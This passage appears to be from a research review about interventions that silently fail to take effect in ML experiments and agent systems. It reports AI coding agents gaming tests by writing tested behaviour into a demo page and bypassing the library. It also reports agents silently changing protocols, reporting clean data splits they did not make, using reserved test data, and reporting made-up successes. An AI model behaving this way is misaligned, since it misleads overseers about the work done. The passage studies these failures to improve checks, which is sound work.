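The defect is older than research agents. Tambon and colleagues, whose definition of a silent bug appeared above, went through 1,168 closed bug reports on Keras, the part of Google's TensorFlow library that most TensorFlow users program with. Three reviewers kept a report if the developers had confirmed and fixed the bug, other people could reproduce it, and it did not stop the program, which left 77 silent bugs. Wrong calculations made up 29.9% of them, wrong parameter settings 20.8%, and faults in saving or reloading a model 13%. Many of the others were less serious, such as a progress bar that flooded the screen.

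One of the parameter bugs prevented changes to the learning rate from taking effect. A user stored the rate in a TensorFlow variable and passed it to the Adam optimiser. One step at a rate of 0.1 moved the trained number from 1.0 to 0.9. The user then set the variable to 0, which should have stopped the training. The program printed the rate as 0.0 at every further step, but the number kept falling, to about 0.005. A researcher who compared a constant learning rate with one lowered in this way would have compared two constant rates. Tambon and colleagues concede that one could blame the user, since Keras has a separate tool for changing the rate, but they point out that there was no warning and that the documentation didn't rule out using a variable.

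Another example suggests that these faults can be hard to trace. A user trained a tiny model to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it again and got 50%. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to weights that changed on reloading. But the printed loss was zero before and after the reload, which means the model gave the right answer almost total confidence on every example. Reloading therefore probably left the weights intact, and the program was miscalculating the accuracy. If so, experienced reviewers blamed the wrong step in a program of about a dozen lines.

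These were bugs in the library, so a user who read every line of their own program would have found nothing wrong. To find the cause, they would have had to search TensorFlow, which had about 290,000 lines in the version that Jia and colleagues counted. The repairs were not always small, either. Tambon and colleagues found a precise fix for only 29 of the 77 bugs, and about half of those fixes combined several kinds of change.

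They also surveyed 103 users of deep-learning software, of whom 72.8% considered silent bugs more problematic than bugs that crash or hang a program. 56% rated wrong parameter settings as hard or very hard to diagnose. The survey went to more than 4,000 email addresses and two Reddit forums, so those who responded may well be people who had already lost time to silent bugs.

### Bugs planted in a working program

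Bug reports leave out bugs that nobody noticed. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by planting bugs themselves. They took a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, in three versions built on Theano, TensorFlow and Keras. An automatic tool then made small changes to lines that the program executes, both in its own code and in the libraries, such as turning a plus into a minus or `is` into `is not`.

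Of the 1,832 altered versions, 1,101 (60%) finished training and printed a result without an error, while 727 crashed and four hung. The versions that finished had a median accuracy close to that of the unaltered programs. Jia and colleagues don't report how many versions kept nearly the same accuracy, but their plots mark 50 as unusually low and 10 as unusually high. Five more had impossible values, including an accuracy of 884,543. By that measure, about 94% of the versions that finished did not stand out.

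Some of these changes disabled a component, which is close to what happens in a no-op. One reversed the condition for applying a layer's activation function, the non-linear step after the layer's weighted sum. The program skipped the step without raising an error, and accuracy fell. Another made training stop early, which cut the training time from about 60 seconds to 6. Running time may therefore reveal faults that the score does not, although most of the altered versions also had ordinary running times.

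One altered version also scored higher than most of the clean ones. Jia and colleagues ran it ten more times and found no significant difference from the clean program. The altered line sent the program down a different branch, but both branches returned the same value.

Changes of that kind could never have mattered in this program, and they inflate the share of bugs that look harmless. The study also covers one application, and Jia and colleagues ran each altered version only once. They compared accuracy for the altered versions as a group, which can't show that any particular change was harmless. Even so, the study supports one step of the argument, which is that a program with an ordinary score may well contain a fault, so a researcher has to look at the code.

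### Tracing 25 modules to the output

Chen and colleagues did this for a whole agent system in October 2026. The system's documentation claims 25 mechanisms with names from cognitive science, such as causal reasoning and a "global workspace" that shares information between modules. For each module, the audit asked four questions:

1. What does the code compute, and on which lines?
2. Is it a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple heuristic under a grander name, an unfinished stub, or a name with nothing behind it?
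3. Does the computed value reach any output?
4. What side effects does the module have?

The third question is the one that matters for a no-op, and Chen and colleagues applied it strictly. They counted a value only if it changed what the program did next or returned, so writing the value to a log was not enough.

None of the 25 modules influenced the program's decisions. In 18 of them, the value never reached any output. In four others, it reached the output only as decoration, such as a label in front of the text. Two did real work and then discarded the result or reported a made-up success. The last one sent a live request to a language model, but included none of the seven results it had calculated.

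Ordinary tools tend to miss all three of the types of idle code that Chen and colleagues distinguish.

| Shape | What happens | Example from the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connected but never called | The program links to a part and never runs it | A filter module connects to four other modules and calls none of them |
| Called but inert | The part runs and does nothing | A method that should broadcast information contains only `pass`, Python's empty statement |
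| Called but content-blind | The part runs without reading its input | 200 different module contents all produce the same "consciousness score", 0.3867 |

A coverage tool lists the lines that ran, so it would show an inert method as working code. A search for unreachable code would also miss the method, because the program does reach it. To find the fault, a reader has to ask what would change if the method returned something else.

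Chen and colleagues then tested 11 of the modules by running them, using criteria fixed in advance. None that had looked dead in the code turned out to be live, though they judged the other 14 modules only by reading the code. They also made repairs to two modules. One was the planner, which searches for a sequence of steps towards a goal and solved one of 36 tasks as shipped. One of its faults was a check that compared a plan's accumulated cost with a limit on its number of steps. The planner solved 23 tasks after four repairs and all 36 after a fifth. Chen and colleagues had predicted that the first four repairs would be enough.

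This is the best evidence for the view, since fixing ordinary bugs turned a near-total failure into complete success. But the repaired planner still doesn't use the "action" term it is named after, so its perfect score shows that the search works and gives no evidence for least-action planning. A researcher who switched that term on and off in the repaired planner would get a null result even though every test passed.

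In the other repair, Chen and colleagues connected a controller's calculated adjustments to its output, and the controller's error fell by 52%. They measured this in a single run, on a task they chose to suit the mechanism.

They also examined one module of a second system, Aura, which calculates how strongly the system's parts depend on one another. Aura has a test meant to keep it from classifying random noise as real dependence. The running program looked up the data for this test in a table that covered only two of four components, found no entry for the one it needed, and skipped the test. It then classified pure noise as an integrated system. The test gave the right answer when Chen and colleagues ran it on its own, so a safeguard that works in isolation can also be a no-op in the running program.

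Language-model agents did the reading for the audit, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how often two readers would agree on a verdict. The audit covered one unnamed repository and a single module of another. It examined an agent's architecture rather than an experiment, so the 18 out of 25 doesn't estimate how often interventions fail to take effect.

Tracing a value through a repository's code would expose a dropped argument or a misspelt key in the arithmetic experiment, but it would not show that a hosted model ignores the `temperature` in the request, because the code that ignores it belongs to another company. It also would not easily show that a steering hook selects an empty range of tokens or that bfloat16 rounds an update away, because each line is valid and the fault depends on the numbers at run time. The claim that anyone can see a no-op by tracing the value is most convincing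 when tracing means following the actual value through a real run.

### Contracts and syntax trees

If these faults can be found by reading the code, a program might be able to find them. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes ABE-Ralph, a system that guides an agent through reproducing a published experiment and then audits the result. Before the agent writes any code, the system writes a contract, a structured text file that lists what the experiment must contain. The sample contract is for dense passage retrieval, a method of finding documents that answer a question. It specifies two sets of questions, the older method that the new one has to beat, the expected scores with a tolerated range, and limits on time and hardware. A contract can also list critical modules, the parts of the method that the code must include.

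After the run, ABE-Ralph makes three checks. One covers the numbers in the results file. In another, a language model acts as a peer reviewer and compares the written report with the paper's claims. The last parses the program into an abstract syntax tree, which represents code as nested elements such as classes, function calls and `if` statements, and searches the tree for each critical module. If a module is missing, the run fails.

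Yu and colleagues applied the system to 30 reproductions of well-known machine-learning methods. They report that 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 reproductions were free of the failures they were looking for. The other 17 had one or more of five types of failure.

| Failure class | Runs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The core method or comparison is missing or replaced | 5 | The agent never ran the baseline that an image generator was supposed to beat on speed |
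| The agent silently changes the protocol | 6 | A summarising model trained from scratch because the download of its pretrained weights failed |
| A small scale reverses the conclusion | 4 | An image model that needs large-scale pretraining lost to older networks |
| The results file uses unexpected names | 2 | "acc" instead of "accuracy" |
| The experiment is incomplete | 16 | A run left out the main image benchmark |

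Only a minority of these failures are no-ops. The clearest case is a run of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Where retrieval failed, the model answered from memory and matched only 1.8% of the reference answers, compared with 42.1% where retrieval worked. This evidence is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Yu and colleagues describe the run differently, saying that the agent replaced a broken generator with text lookups.

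The counts also depend on how the system assigns the classes. It searches its verification results for phrases such as "from scratch" or "never started", so it could miss a failure described in other words. Yu and colleagues did not plant known faults to see how many the checks would miss, so some of the 13 clean runs could contain undetected faults.

The paper reports ablations meant to measure what each check contributes. Removing the numerical check lowered the average score by 0.7 points, removing the syntax check by 1.6, and removing the reviewer by 5.5. But the appendix shows that these ablations removed instructions from the agent's prompt. According to the published pseudocode, the same evaluation, including the syntax check, ran in every condition. If so, the 1.6-point drop measures the effect of losing guidance about reference code, and the value of the syntax check remains unknown.

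### A component that a flag has switched off

The disabled component is a harder case for this kind of audit than the missing one. Suppose that a researcher adds a layer to the arithmetic model, meant to help it check its calculations, and lists `CheckLayer` in the contract as a critical module:

```python
class CheckLayer(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, config):
        super().__init__()
        self.enabled = config.get("use_check", False)
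        self.inner = nn.Linear(4096, 4096)

    def forward(self, hidden):
        if self.enabled:
            hidden = hidden + self.inner(hidden)
        return hidden
```

The model calls this layer on every token. The configuration file contains `"use_chek": true`, so `enabled` is false and the layer returns its input unchanged.

The syntax check in the pseudocode passes the program because it finds the name `CheckLayer` in the program's syntax tree. Yu and colleagues also give a formula for a fuller check, which compares the program's graph of function calls with that of the reference method. The program with the disabled layer would probably pass that too, because the call to `self.inner` is in the code whether or not it ever runs. Switching the layer off in a settings file doesn't change the graph, as replacing it with an empty layer would.

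The numerical check would do little better. In the pseudocode, it confirms only that the results file has entries for each dataset and for the method. Under the paper's stricter formula, the method must beat the baseline, as in the original study, and score close to its published result. Suppose the published scores were 73% for the method and 70% for the baseline, with the 5% tolerance from the sample contract. The method would then need at least 69.35% to be close enough.

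With the layer switched off, both conditions have a true accuracy of 70%. On 500 questions each, with independent answers, a single run falls below 69.35% with probability 0.38, and both do so with probability 0.38² = 0.14. Otherwise the higher of the two scores clears the bar, and half the time that score belongs to the method. The disabled method therefore passes with probability

(1 − 0.14) / 2 = 0.43.

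The reviewing model receives the written report, which would say that the layer was in use. A later step in ABE-Ralph could still expose the fault, because it asks Claude to compare the program with the contract and correct it. A careful reader could find the fault there by opening the configuration file and following `use_check` to its default value. This is the same check as the audit's third question, and it requires knowing which settings the run used.

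The sample contract for passage retrieval lists no critical modules. If the program treats the missing entry as an empty list, the syntax check has nothing to search for and passes any code. Passage retrieval is one of the 13 runs that Yu and colleagues count as clean.

### Tests that pass without the library

Programmers usually guard against defects with tests, but code can pass by doing only what the tests check. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this in *Building to the Test*, using GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with Claude Opus 4.7 in half of the runs and GPT-5.5 in the other half. The agent had to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. A suite of 222 hidden tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's, working through a demonstration page because a library can't be clicked on directly.

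In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests and wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12, it could run the tests and see which ones failed, but not how they worked. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests, and the other, in which the agent never ran the tests, passed 161. But in seven of the 12, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version of that behaviour was either unused or missing.

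Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the library method behind a feature with a no-op and running that feature's tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns passed both before and after the change, so the library's resizing code had no part in the result. In a Claude run whose page did use the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29 tests, while the other 17 still passed without the method that does the resizing. All 12 unused pieces of library code that they tested this way proved irrelevant to the score, and all three pieces that they had classified as working proved necessary.

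The prompt did not reliably prevent the problem. It always asked for reusable parts, and in one condition it also described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. In that condition, the GPT-5.5 agent used the tests in two runs and still bypassed its library in both. The Claude agent did so only under the looser prompt. These differences are weak evidence about agents in general, because the experiment covered one task and one product, with three runs for each combination.

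The same thing can happen in an experiment. An agent that drops the instruction from the arithmetic prompts might still write this test:

```python
assert build_prompt("2 + 2 = ?", "Check it.").startswith("Check it.")
```

The test passes, because `build_prompt` works and the test never runs the faulty line that calls it.

Other evidence supports this view. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, in real open-source projects. The agents completed 95% of requests given singly but only 51% in chains. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the drop to mistakes the agents missed because they declared a request finished once their own tests passed. They also report that agents could not catch such mistakes by reviewing code, which casts some doubt on audits like Chen and colleagues' that rely on agents to read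 code. However, Chen and colleagues asked their agents a narrower question, about where a value goes, and the results of the later experiments agreed with the agents' answers.

A defender of the code view can reply that the trace worked for Ma and colleagues even though the test suite did not. They had classified each piece of library code by reading which functions the page called, and the no-op replacement confirmed every verdict they tested. A researcher can run a similar check in the arithmetic experiment by emptying the instruction just before the program builds the prompts, then comparing the prompts with those of the original run. If they are identical, the instruction never reached the original prompts. Comparing scores would be much less informative because scores vary by chance.

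Comparing the answers under a fixed seed is more sensitive, but it can lead to the opposite error. One module that Chen and colleagues audited resets the random-number generator for the whole program each time it stores a memory. Nothing the module computes reaches an output, but in their test the reset changed an unrelated random draw from 0.3238 to 0.5356. A researcher who removed this module would see other parts of the program behave differently and could easily conclude that the module had been working.

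## The view that the fault lies in the experiment's design

The three reviewers who blamed changed weights for a drop from 100% to 50% accuracy were probably wrong, even though the program was only about a dozen lines long. People who blame an experiment's design start from cases like this. Reading code shows what a program should do, but both people and agents misread it. Code also leaves out much of what decides whether a change takes effect, such as the length of a steering vector or how a hosted service handles an option it doesn't support. On this view, an experiment has to measure whether the intervention took effect separately from the score.

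The arithmetic experiment measured only the score, which had to show both whether the instruction reached the model and whether it helped. If the program had stored each answer with the prompt that produced it, the researcher could have counted the prompts containing the instruction. A dropped argument, a misspelt key or a stale cache would each have given a count of 0 out of 500, even if nobody had anticipated those faults. Readers of the paper can also judge a figure such as "500 of 500" without opening the code.

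### Manipulation checks and Type III errors

Psychologists call this separate measurement a manipulation check. For *The Psychology of Affiliation* (1959), Stanley Schachter wanted to know whether frightened people prefer to wait in company. He told some volunteers to expect painful electric shocks and others to expect mild ones, and also asked them how nervous they felt. If both groups had felt equally calm, he could not have learned anything about the effect of fear from equal preferences for company.

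Evaluators of schools and social programmes face the same problem on a larger scale. A district adopts a new reading scheme, test scores stay flat, and the evaluator concludes that the scheme doesn't work, although most teachers never taught it. Charters and Jones warned about this in *On the Risk of Appraising Non-Events in Program Evaluation* (1973). Dobson and Cook called it a Type III error in *Avoiding Type III Error in Program Evaluation* (1980). The name follows statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a missed effect, though statisticians have also used "Type III" for other mistakes. A larger sample reduces the risk of a Type II error, but if the scheme was never taught, it makes the mistaken conclusion more convincing without correcting it.

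Research agents make these checks easier. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that researchers used to skip attempts to break their own results because such attempts took time. An agent can now make one with about as little effort as the original analysis, which is close to none, so they propose that every claim made with an agent's help should come with its best refutation attempt. They write about the analysis of existing data, where there is no intervention to deliver, but their contrast between software and science helps to explain why interventions that never take effect go unnoticed. A coding agent can catch bad programs by running and testing them, but an experiment's code can pass those tests even when the experiment measures nothing.

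Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that higher vitamin D goes with less depression and the other to find no link, and both succeeded. The first reported a depression score 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), or 0.0045 points lower per unit. The second reported a change of +0.0005 points per unit (p = 0.855), with an interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out, and the two results conflict less than the paper suggests.

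### Checks on a single batch

Suppose the researcher with the 500 arithmetic questions now tries steering. At a strength of 2, a hook at layer 16 adds a vector of length 1 that represents "check each calculation". The model answers in batches of eight. The baseline scores 70.0% and the steered condition 70.6%. The researcher doesn't know that the intervention has two faults. The hook takes item 0 of the layer's output, as older code did, so it steers only the first prompt in each batch. The steering is also very weak, because it adds a vector of length 2 to a residual stream of length about 200.

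```python
calls = 0
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    hidden = output[0]
    if calls == 1:
        print("added:", (strength * vector).norm(), "stream:", hidden.norm(dim=-1).mean())
    hidden += strength * vector
```

The easiest check is to log the value inside the hook, where it is used. If a misspelt option had reset the strength, the program would print an added length of 0, even though the saved configuration still contained a 2. Here it prints an added length of about 2 and a stream length of about 200, so the researcher can see that the vector is 1% as long as the stream. The log can't show whether the next layer received the change.

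For a prompt-based intervention, the value to log is the final text the model reads. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied small agents that must either act on a request or ask one question about it. In 45% to 67% of episodes, their models asked a question, got an answer, and asked again. The prompt for the next step had left out the agent's earlier question. Adding it eliminated the repeated questions in both models they tested.

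Counting hook calls also takes almost no compute, but the researcher has to work out the expected number first. The 500 questions make 63 batches, and if each batch generates 200 tokens, the model runs 200 times per batch, so the counter should reach 12,600. A count of 0 means that the model bypassed the hook, as happened once with compiled code. A count of 63 means that the hook ran only on the prompts and missed almost all of the answers. In this experiment the count is exactly 12,600, but the hook edits the wrong slice every time. A hook with a missing `return` would also produce the expected count.

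Comparing outputs on one fixed input is the first check that can find the slicing fault. It takes three runs of the model on the same batch:

```python
plain   = next_token_scores(batch)     # hook off
again   = next_token_scores(batch)     # hook off: any difference is numerical noise
steered = next_token_scores(batch)     # hook on
print((steered - plain).abs().max(dim=-1).values)
```

The comparison uses the scores that the model gives to every possible next token, because a small change can leave the chosen token the same. With a batch of eight prompts, the program should print eight numbers well above the noise. Here only one number is above the noise, and the other seven are zero. The check covers only the first token of the answer, so it can't show whether the hook works for the rest.

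Zavattari and colleagues made a similar comparison, measuring the difference between the scores for the word that opens a question and the word that opens an action, with and without steering. They then had the models write full replies. In these replies, steering switched 97% of Qwen2.5-3B's needless questions to actions. Of all the replies, 99% had the right form and 95% acted on the correct item.

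The researcher can also compare the weights before and after the experiment. Steering trains nothing, so the weights must stay the same. If they differ, the two conditions used different models, which can happen when an ablation sets a matrix to zero and the program never restores it. In a fine-tuning experiment, only the intended weights must change, though this doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour changes. The comparison should use the checkpoint that the evaluation program loads. A published parameter count is sometimes enough for a first check. Zavattari and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on all 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B, with 15 million trainable parameters, and another on layers 24 to 31, with 3.3 million. Eight of 36 layers should hold 22% of the 15 million, or 3.3 million, so the restriction probably worked as described.

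### Checks that need more runs

After fixing the slice, the researcher sets the strength to 0, leaves the hook attached and checks that the answers match the baseline. If both runs always choose the most likely token, all 500 answers should match on deterministic hardware. A mismatch means that the steered condition differs from the baseline in some other way, such as its number format or prompt template. This check alone cannot show that the hook works, because a hook that never takes effect also passes.

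Zavattari and colleagues applied the same idea to their evaluation program, which first had to reproduce the unedited model's earlier behaviour. On OLMo-3-7B it failed to do so because it didn't stop when the model finished its turn. The next speaker's role was added to the end of the reply, so an action on item `d1` became an action on `d1user`. This made the unedited model look worse than it was, and would have made every edited model look better by comparison. After the repair, the rates of needless questions agreed within 8 points in all 13 evaluations. That tolerance is fairly loose and would miss many of the small differences that researchers look for.

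*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent that reproduces a published baseline before it disables any component of a biological model. The agent ranks components by the absolute change in score and counts a change of at least 5% as critical. Reproducing the baseline first guards against a broken starting point, but an ablation that never took effect would still give a change near zero, and the agent would class the component as unimportant. It would then tend to move away from that component in later experiments, because it rewards each run for the size of the change, minus a penalty for the computation used, and favours kinds of ablation that have scored well. The agent identified the critical components with 93.3% accuracy across three models, so such failures can't have happened often to components that mattered.

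Raising the steering strength until the output must change is a stronger test of delivery. At a strength of 200, the steering vector is as long as the residual stream, and the model should stop answering the arithmetic questions correctly. If the score stays at 70%, the vector isn't reaching the model. The size of the drop also shows how many trials the hook reaches. With the slicing fault still in place, the vector would ruin only 63 answers, and the score would drop to about 61%, because the model would still get 70% of the other 437 questions right.

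Intermediate doses help distinguish a weak intervention from an ineffective one. Zavattari and colleagues chose two doses in advance. The milder one moved the model's activation to a value typical of episodes in which the model acted, and the stronger one moved it further by the average gap between episodes of acting and episodes of asking.

| Model | Needless questions tested | Switched at the milder dose | Switched at the stronger dose |
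| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74 | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76 | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 79 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 81 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 75% | 100% |

An experimenter who tried only the milder dose on Gemma, with 20 test cases, would have seen about two successes on average and could easily have concluded that the direction was ineffective.

The researcher should test these doses on the same kind of prompt that the experiment uses. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models in ordinary chat and then in an agent format with tools and several turns, and estimated the strength that gives half of the maximum effect for each model. That strength was 17.0 in chat and 6.2 in the agent format for stopping Qwen2.5-7B from refusing requests, and 4.8 and 5.9 for making Llama-3.1-8B refuse more. Each unit of requested strength moved Llama's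 residual stream 19.3% further in the agent format, so weak delivery can't explain why Llama needed a higher strength there. Pinto measured this movement for only three combinations of model and behaviour, at one strength each.

A very large dose changes the output by breaking the model. In one of Pinto's tests, with OLMo-2-7B in the agent format, steering produced almost complete refusal at strength 30, but only 23% of the responses were still coherent. At strength 43, the effect was gone and almost no responses were coherent. A curve fitted to these points put the half-effect strength at 37, which Pinto had never tested. Pinto dropped the case, although it was the largest shift in the direction where shifts were hardest to find. An output change at an extreme dose therefore proves that the vector reaches the model, but not that it does what its name suggests.

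A positive control takes the most work of these checks, because the researcher first needs a condition known to produce an effect. For the arithmetic experiment, it could be a vector that has already made this model refuse requests, sent through the same hook and script. If refusals don't rise, the fault lies in the set-up. The researcher can test the scoring separately by adding the correct answer to some prompts, so that the model gets those questions right. With a baseline of 70%, adding answers to 133 of the 500 prompts should raise the score by 8 points, a gain that this experiment detects about four times in five. If this control succeeds, a researcher hoping for a gain of 3 points learns that the scoring works but the test is too small.

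Pinto used a similar control to choose which models to study, keeping only those whose refusal rate moved by at least 25 points under steering in chat. The threshold matters because a model that refuses only 20% of requests can't drop by more than 20 points, however well the steering works. Zavattari and colleagues screened models for the same reason and kept five of thirteen model families. Three of the rejected families asked a question in all 100 unambiguous cases, so there were no direct actions to compare with.

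### What the checks found in practice

*Human Interventions as Labels* credits its checks with catching five bugs "before they could become conclusions". In the appendix, Zavattari and colleagues give a more mixed account, saying that two of the bugs would have produced a false conclusion. One was the reply that ran into the next speaker's role, and the other was a faulty version of OLMo-3 with an attention weight that nobody had filled in. A test that required different prompts to give different activations exposed the faulty model, whose activations at the last token were identical across prompts. Without that test, the researchers would have steered a model whose activations had nothing to do with the question.

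The other three bugs are weaker evidence for automatic checks. One model had stayed on the slow processor and another run used up the graphics card's memory, but neither problem threatened a result. The third bug involved activations in the wrong numerical form for a dictionary of features. A large reconstruction error prompted an audit, but the repair only lowered the error from 8.65 to 8.58. Zavattari and colleagues then read the code and found that the error measure itself was faulty. None of the five bugs was a plain no-op, though a model that ignores its prompt is close to one.

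Pinto's paper makes a different distinction. An autonomous research loop ran the experiments, and Pinto reports planned studies that never ran separately from those that ran but failed a check of their own. Two studies never ran. One would have edited the agent format to see whether this changed the effective dose, at an estimated cost of $205. The planning program did not launch it because a free test showed that the planned measurement couldn't rank the edits in any of six settings. The other would have tested two geometric measures of steerability. The third study ran, and tested whether reusing the key-value cache between turns changes the result. The loop generated 7,400 responses with reuse and 7,400 without, but one set covered 199 questions and the other 200. A rule written in advance required both sets to cover the same questions, so Pinto left the comparison unscored. If the paper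 had listed all three studies as "no effect", readers would have taken them as the same kind of evidence.

PagerDuty, which sells incident-management software, recorded in every trial whether the intervention was delivered, and found cases where it wasn't. *Evidence Over Anecdotes* (Martinelli Benedetti, 2026) compares two ways of giving engineering standards to Claude Code. One put them all in a single skill, which is guidance the agent loads when it needs it. The other split them into several skills by subject. In both versions, the same agent hook told the agent on every prompt to consult the standards. Each version ran three times on each of 15 tasks, for 45 trials.

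In three of the 45 trials with split skills, the agent loaded no skill. In two of these it worked without any standards, and in the third it found the documents by itself. A model that judged the transcripts gave these three trials an average of 1.3 out of 5 for following the standards. The average for all 45 trials was 3.89, against 4.04 with the single skill, which looks like a slight loss of quality. In the 42 trials where a skill loaded, the average was 4.07, so the three failures account for the whole gap.

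The two worst cases showed up in the transcripts, which contained no call to a skill, but not in the finished code changes. Checking only one run of each task would not have been enough, since the same prompt led the agent to load the skill in one repetition and not in another. Martinelli Benedetti concludes that splitting the skills made selection the weak point. That may be right, but three failures with one design and none with the other are little evidence that the designs differ. If both were equally reliable, all three failures would occur with the same design about one time in four.

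Another experimenter checked that the intervention was in place before running any agent, but the check stopped too early. The blog post *I Tried to Prove Agent-Readiness Saves Tokens. 52 Runs Later, I Can't* tests whether files such as AGENTS.md, which describe a code project to an agent, make coding agents cheaper to run. The blogger made two copies of a project, added three files to one, and scored both with a program that rates how easily an agent can navigate a project. The plain copy scored 66 and the other 95. The blogger explains that without this step, "no effect" would look the same as a treatment that never applied.

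The score showed that the files were in the project, but not that the agent read them. In the runs where the agent read the project over a network, the server logs recorded 70 requests, none of which opened a text file of the kind the blogger had added. When the agent worked on a local copy, it read only the first 60 of AGENTS.md's 142 lines and missed the section most relevant to the question. The added files had almost no way to affect the network runs, yet the condition that included them cost 17% more in one set of runs and 30% more in the other. With five runs per condition and a sixfold spread in how much the agent read, chance could easily produce such gaps. The agent also answered all 52 questions correctly, so no treatment could have raised its success rate.

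### Checks that never run

The main objection to this view is that a check is also code, or sometimes only a sentence in a plan, and can fail in the same way as the experiment if the same agent writes both. Fawcett's blocking hook was a safeguard of this kind. It crashed on every call and let the write go ahead.

*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an autonomous program that was learning to recognise songs by the band Goose from live recordings. The plan required separate training and test data. The program split pairs of recordings instead of the recordings themselves, so the same performance could appear in both sets, but its report showed a clean split.

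Meiklejohn wrote a stricter plan for the next attempt, reserving 25 recordings of five songs for a final test that nobody was to open until the method was finished. The program used 22 of them during development because only a label in a data file marked them as reserved. The plan also ruled out treating the first and last 90 seconds of each track as composed music, but the code still did so. Meiklejohn later found 1,120 files from the abandoned work in shared storage. A new analysis had used 131 of them to set a threshold, though removing them barely changed it. Meiklejohn's remedy is a program that stops when the code doesn't match the written method.

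Code that enforces a rule can fail in the same way as these written rules. For steering in chat, Pinto also required the chosen vector to beat random vectors of the same length. The program stored a result for this condition, but no later step read that result, so the condition never excluded anything. Applying it afterwards removes one combination of model and behaviour and leaves the main finding intact. Pinto also searched the project for every verdict that its 299 decision rules could return. For two rules in a finished study, no code could produce any verdict.

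A defender of the design view can answer that the checks themselves need checking, and that this takes little work. In the steering experiment, the researcher can delete the line that adds the vector and confirm that the fixed-batch comparison now prints eight zeros. If it still prints large numbers, the comparison is broken. Pinto's project tested its checks this way, by planting faults for them to find, but still missed a real fault. A check on a figure's caption read a different file from the one that went into the paper. The planted fault was in that wrong file too, so the check found it, but the published caption had lost a warning that one case didn't count as evidence. Pinto reports that a separate adversarial review caught the omission.

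Planted faults therefore protect against a check that can't fail, but not against a shared misunderstanding of what to check. Records from a system the experimenter didn't write give better protection. Martinelli Benedetti compared the experiment's logs with the agent platform's session records and found a rule that had counted harmless messages containing the word "error" as failures.

### A delivered change that was not the intended one

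A steering vector could pass all seven checks and still change the wrong thing. The researcher might have built it from answers that check each calculation but are also longer. If the score rises, the vector may have helped by making the model write more.

Zavattari and colleagues ran into this problem with Gemma-2-2B. They compared their vector for the decision to ask with a "style" vector, built from the difference between prompts that tell the agent always to ask and prompts that tell it never to ask. At the milder dose, the decision vector switched 9 of 76 needless questions to actions, and the style vector switched all 76. On Qwen2.5-3B, the decision vector switched 15 of 74 and the style vector switched 5. The two vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions in Qwen but overlapped considerably in Gemma. A delivery check on Gemma would have confirmed that the decision vector arrived,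 but it would not have shown that a vector built for something else worked far better.

Control interventions can also fail to take effect. The random vectors used as a control barely changed the model's activations, so their failure to switch any of the needless questions at the chosen layers is weak evidence that the decision vector is special. The procedure moved each activation to a value typical of the acting episodes along the chosen direction, and the two groups of episodes have nearly the same average along a random direction. In a later test on Gemma, the random features used as a control were inactive on the test cases, so changing them did nothing. Zavattari and colleagues disclose both limits. A control that barely changes the activations makes any working intervention look specific, so researchers need to check that the control was delivered as much as they need to check the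 main condition.

Sometimes an experiment changes more than the intervention it names. Pinto's chat format included an instruction encouraging the model to comply, and the agent format did not, so the comparison between formats also tested the removal of that instruction. *Autonomous Research Agents* criticises a cruder version of this problem, in which an agent changes the method, the dataset and a setting at once and credits the difference in results to its own idea. Each of the three changes could pass a manipulation check, but finding out which one mattered requires further conditions that change one thing at a time.

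## The view that the fault lies in how null results are judged

On this view, interventions that never take effect go unnoticed because researchers, agents and reviewers accept a null result as a finding without asking whether the experiment could have produced any other. People find a dropped argument only by opening the code or printing the prompts, and they need a reason to look. A crash gives them one, and so does an absurd score. If the instruction to check each calculation seemed to raise the score by 12 points, colleagues would probably ask whether the answers had leaked into the prompts. But if the two conditions score 70.0% and 70.6%, the researcher writes that the instruction had no effect and moves on.

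Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 experiments contain a serious bug. Ten crash, four give absurd scores, and in the other six the intervention never takes effect but the score looks ordinary. Researchers notice and repair the first 14, which leaves 94 sound experiments. If 30 of those find an effect and 64 don't, there are 70 null results in total, and in six of them (9%) the intervention never took effect. More debugging of the same kind would not lower that figure, because researchers start debugging only when a program crashes or gives an absurd score.

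### A penalty on the wrong vectors

The best-documented case is a paper that a research agent wrote from start to finish. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners that proposes ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and writes the paper. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop that invites negative results, at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones.

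People chose what to submit but did not edit the code or the text. The system proposed about forty ideas, and the team picked three. For each idea, the team ran the whole process several times and submitted the manuscript it judged best for coherence and scientific quality.

The successful paper, *Compositional Regularization* (2025), is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system's original plan included standard tests of this ability and real translation tasks, but the finished paper uses short sums such as `3+4` and `7*2`.

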